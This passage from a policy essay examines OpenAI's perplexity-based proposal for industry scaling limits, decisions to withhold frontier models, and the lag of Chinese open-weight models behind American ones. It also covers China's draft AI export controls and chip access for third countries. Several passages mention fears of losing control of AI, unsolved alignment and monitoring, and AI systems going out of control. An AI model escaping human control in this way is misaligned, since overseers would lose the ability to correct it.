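Pachocki argues that large new abilities have appeared after changes in score that look small, and that nobody knew beforehand at which score they would appear. The change from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He also thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements in training methods as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety research could keep up.

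The measure has serious gaps. Pachocki concedes that different developers use different data, and that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though the models are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity but has not named them.

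He also set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing a Reuters report, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it. Without those details, a company can endorse the idea, as Altman did, and continue as before.

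Pachocki wants the limits to apply to all labs because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. Even so, in a September essay published by OpenAI, he had promised that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki also gave the best argument against stopping, which is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and to stop other AI systems that go out of control.

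Microsoft responded by publishing a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, close to the score for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic had not published its own score. thezvi suggests that securities law may have made this difficult, because the company was in the quiet period after its stock market listing, which would last until December 14. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

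Even without an agreed limit, outsiders could roughly estimate how far behind civilians were if companies regularly published scores for their internal models as well as their public ones. This would make a lead harder to hide, which may be why some companies would rather not publish.

### Caution, advantage and pressure from rivals

Fear of misuse explains most of the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI blocked exploit writing but not office work, and it gave security teams more access once they had verified their identity. Fear of losing control is a much better explanation for the pauses in training and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI gave up research time or sales for them and no filter would have solved the problem.

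OpenAI's product releases show less sign of a desire to keep a research lead. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released after rating it "High" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI sold it for 20% less than its predecessor, although Apollo's forecast implied that a company would keep such a model to itself. However, OpenAI also strengthened its defences against distillation and did not release the stronger model behind the mathematical results. Caution, a wish to keep its advantage and high running costs could each explain why it withheld that model, and the public evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

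Competition clearly affected the releases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched new flagships within ten days in November. Anthropic cut the price of its public model, and eight days later OpenAI set the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. With rivals this close, OpenAI had a strong reason to release GPT-6.2 despite its known weaknesses, though no public document shows that this was the deciding factor.

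But competition did not lead to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra or the model that wrote the manuscripts. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra as its top public model for seven more weeks while Google and Anthropic released new ones. According to thezvi, Epoch's index rated Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equally, so neither company needed to sell anything better. Serious pressure to release an internal model would begin when a rival sold something comparable, and the holder of a decisive capability would have no such rival.

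## China: open release and tightening control

If an American company withholds a model, a Chinese rival is the most likely source of a comparable model that anyone can download. Most of China's leading AI companies publish the weights of many of their models, so as long as they stay close behind American companies, an American restriction keeps an ability from the public for months at most. But Beijing has begun to put export controls on the same models, so outsiders may not always be able to count on Chinese releases.

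### Why a developer that trails gives its model away

Few customers will pay much for the second-best model while the best one is on sale. Many more will try it if it is free, including foreign firms that would never send their data to a Chinese server. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the country's developers as fast followers that gave up revenue in exchange for trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition. Chinese models held several of the top places in June on the usage leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, as customers looked for ways to spend less on AI, according to Axios.

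Outside programmers also adapt a published model, build tools for it and report its faults, and the developer can use their work. When others run the model, the developer does not have to answer every request itself, which helps Chinese companies because they have less computing power than American ones.

A free model also limits what the leader can charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer from the leading model is worth $10 to a customer, while an answer from the open model is worth $8 and costs $2 to produce on rented chips. The open model leaves the customer $6 ahead, so the leader can charge no more than $4 to match it. Without the open model, it could have charged nearly $10. The follower earns nothing directly, but its rival has less money for the next model.

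The follower gives up fairly little by publishing its weights. They reveal the model's structure, but the leader already has a better model, and the follower can keep its training data and code private. Other followers probably learn the most. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, DeepSeek and Alibaba could study it as easily as any company in California could.

These incentives weaken when a company has customers willing to pay. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept Qwen4-Max closed. Evidently, a company can prefer selling a model to giving it away even if it doesn't lead the world.

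### How long an American restriction can last

Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the leading closed ones, similar to the Mozilla estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. But the two security evaluations that Axios reported in June found no gap.

An evaluator can estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. If a closed model first scored 60% on a test in January and an open model first does so in May, the lag is four months, even if closed models have reached 75% by then.

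Such estimates can differ for several reasons. A general index averages many skills, and a developer may be further behind in some than in others. Two models look equal on a test that is too easy because both get nearly everything right. For example, Kimi K2.7 found the same minor flaws as Fable 5, but this is little evidence of its ability to write difficult exploits, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. The choice of American model also matters, since few testers could use Mythos and the filters on public models block much cyber work. A single strong release can also change the gap suddenly. Chinese models could therefore match the American ones on some cyber tests and still be months behind on harder work.

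The table adds four and seven months to the dates when American companies announced or released their models. The resulting dates are projections, and nobody has shown that an open model reached the same level on any of them.

| American model | Date in 2026 | Four months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced | April 7 | August 7 | November 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released | June 9 | October 9 | January 9, 2027 |
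| GPT-5.6, previewed | June 26 | October 26 | January 26, 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, released | September 3 | January 3, 2027 | April 3, 2027 |

The export-control order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13, so both ended long before an open equivalent was expected. Project Glasswing had a harder task because defenders repaired flaws much more slowly than they found them. If the four-month estimate is right, attackers could have downloaded a model about as good as Mythos Preview in August, before defenders had repaired most of the flaws.

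A controller that withheld everything might have a lead of more than four months. The estimates come from a period when American companies sold most of their best models soon after building them, which let rivals distil them and see what was possible. Rivals would lose that help if the controller stopped selling. The controller would also gain any time it had used the model internally before anyone else knew about it, which was six weeks for Mythos Preview.

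### What Beijing already requires and what it has proposed

The first reports of tighter control came from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, said that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to AI models. The limits might cover both open and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The sources did not know whether or when the limits would take effect. Officials had also suggested punishing the theft or leak of AI technology under national security law.

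American secrecy seems to have encouraged this. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in software and attack Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, argued that China should build its own equivalent.

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which contains a rule that took effect that day and a much larger proposal. The newspaper 新京报's *两部门就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见* (2026) prints the text. The rule requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. Registration covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it to foreign users and letting a foreign owner take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must state who will receive the technology, where, for what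 use and at roughly what price.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns companies not to confuse the duty to register with the export licences that the ministries have only proposed. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of Beijing requiring registration while a list was still a draft, and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license.

The proposal would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, banning the export of 6 and requiring a licence for 17. Until the ministries adopt it, the existing catalogue applies, including the changes in 商务部、科技部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). The consultation closed on November 15. Five days later, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, still described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled.

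The ban would cover AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and powerful agents built for defence or core government systems. It would also cover models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Beijing would restrict more openly offensive tools more tightly than tools that defenders also use, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their tiers of access.

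The clause that matters most for open release requires a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of the strongest models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of these conditions:

- training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

No Chinese model released by October 20 is thought to have met the first condition. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. ChinaTalk lists four models that meet the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. As its name indicates, the Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion, or about 4%, at a time. This design saves computing power, so a threshold based only on training calculations would miss many of China's strongest models.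 DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai models were below 2 trillion parameters, but ChinaTalk expects the companies' next releases to exceed that size. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

How a foreigner gets the model would matter as much as how strong it is. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives the Ministry of Commerce's explanation of its revised catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The table shows how that explanation would apply to a model that needs a licence.

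| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | No control |
| As a light version running on the user's own device | No control |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No control |
| By downloading newly published weights | Licence, which the ministry would grant automatically |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
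| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which treated a foreigner's mere use of Fable 5 as an export. Beijing would let foreigners use its strongest models as much as they like, provided that the technology itself stays in Chinese hands. The Chinese approach disrupts customers far less, but it gives companies a reason to sell access instead of publishing weights, and a company or its government can later withdraw that access.

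Beijing has tightened control over foreign buyers and investors too. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities forced the companies to reverse the deal, and the registration rule now explicitly covers such takeovers. In June 2026, Beijing tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data, and the July talks covered new limits on who may invest in AI start-ups.

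### Would a Chinese leader stop publishing?

If Chinese companies publish because they are behind, a company that took the lead would probably stop. None had an overall lead by the end of 2026, so this prediction has not been tested directly. The October draft is the best available evidence of what the state would do.

Parts of the proposed export controls look designed to protect an advantage. One condition depends on a model's rank at the time of export, so it would keep covering the leading models, while a model that fell out of the top ten could escape it. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Older models are usually less dangerous too, so both rules could also reflect a fear of misuse. But a model can reach the top ten through high usage, which makes it more commercially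 valuable but no more effective as a weapon.

*中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, interprets the list the same way. It argues that most of the 40 technologies, which also include solar and medical ones, are in fields where China is at or near the front. It recalls that Chinese solar companies helped create their own competitors by selling production lines abroad. On this view, China mostly worried about being cut off while it trailed, and now has technology of its own to protect. Some entries don't fit this explanation, such as software that translates China's minority languages, which the draft probably restricts more for internal security than to protect an industrial lead.

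However, publication has continued. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered after October 16 and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The commentary also says that leading companies helped draft the list and that officials changed the AI entries in response. The account has an interest in calming foreign customers, but outsiders can check whether a model is available to download.

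Beijing also says repeatedly that it supports open source. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), says open releases will get near-immediate approval. Even Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who favours export controls on the most advanced technology, expects China to keep releasing open models that are popular worldwide, as Rediff reported.

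That promise is most reliable while Chinese models trail American ones. An automatic licence would give officials advance notice of a release, and the ministry could later stop granting such licences without a new law. It would have little reason to do so for a model four months behind the American ones, but a strong reason if the model were decisive.

The draft contains no limits on Chinese civilians, but it could still affect them. A developer cannot put weights online for Chinese users only. If the state stopped a company from releasing weights to foreigners, Chinese universities and small firms would also lose the free download and would have to buy access or sign a contract for the weights.

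A company with a lead might keep its model's weights private before the state asked it to. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 when it had a product to sell, and Alibaba has done the same with Qwen4-Max. A modest Chinese lead would therefore most likely lead to a good model being sold through an interface, with older ones still free. Most civilians would still have access, though on terms that the company and Beijing could change.

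### Countries that rely on someone else's model

Open weights have so far given countries without a leading developer some protection against losing access to AI. An Indian bank that downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it cannot count on getting the next version. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Qwen face uncertainty about future releases, foreign deployment and commercial use.

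Running even a downloaded model requires chips. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with 2 trillion parameters fills 2,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. Loading one copy takes 25 of these chips, and handling users' requests takes additional memory. The United States controls the export of such chips and tightened its rules again in November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need licences for advanced chips, unless the chips go to American companies that meet reporting requirements.

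The same rule also restricts the overseas data centres for which Beijing promises easy licences. Exporters will need an American licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. By the same arithmetic, 750 H100s are enough to load 30 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model. To avoid American models, a government might invite a Chinese company to build a large local service, but it would need Washington's permission for the chips.

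Both powers also compete for these customers. On the day the chip rule came out, the US Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will offer foreign buyers full packages of chips, models and applications, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. China promises easier technology exports to other members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and more help for poorer countries. This rivalry gives third countries some bargaining power, just as competition from Galileo did for GPS users, but only while both sides have something comparable to offer.

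Cuéllar, whose company sells one of these models, told a conference in India that to have sovereignty in AI, a country needs its own data centres, scientists and developers, and a plan for using the technology, not just a promise of continued access. He named Brazil and Indonesia among the countries whose views should count. Less than three weeks earlier, the US government had put both on its list for chip licences.

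Few countries can build all of that quickly, so most will probably buy access and keep downloaded models as a reserve. Models that are a few months old are good enough for running a bank or a hospital, but they would be little help against a state that had used those months to build a decisive capability.
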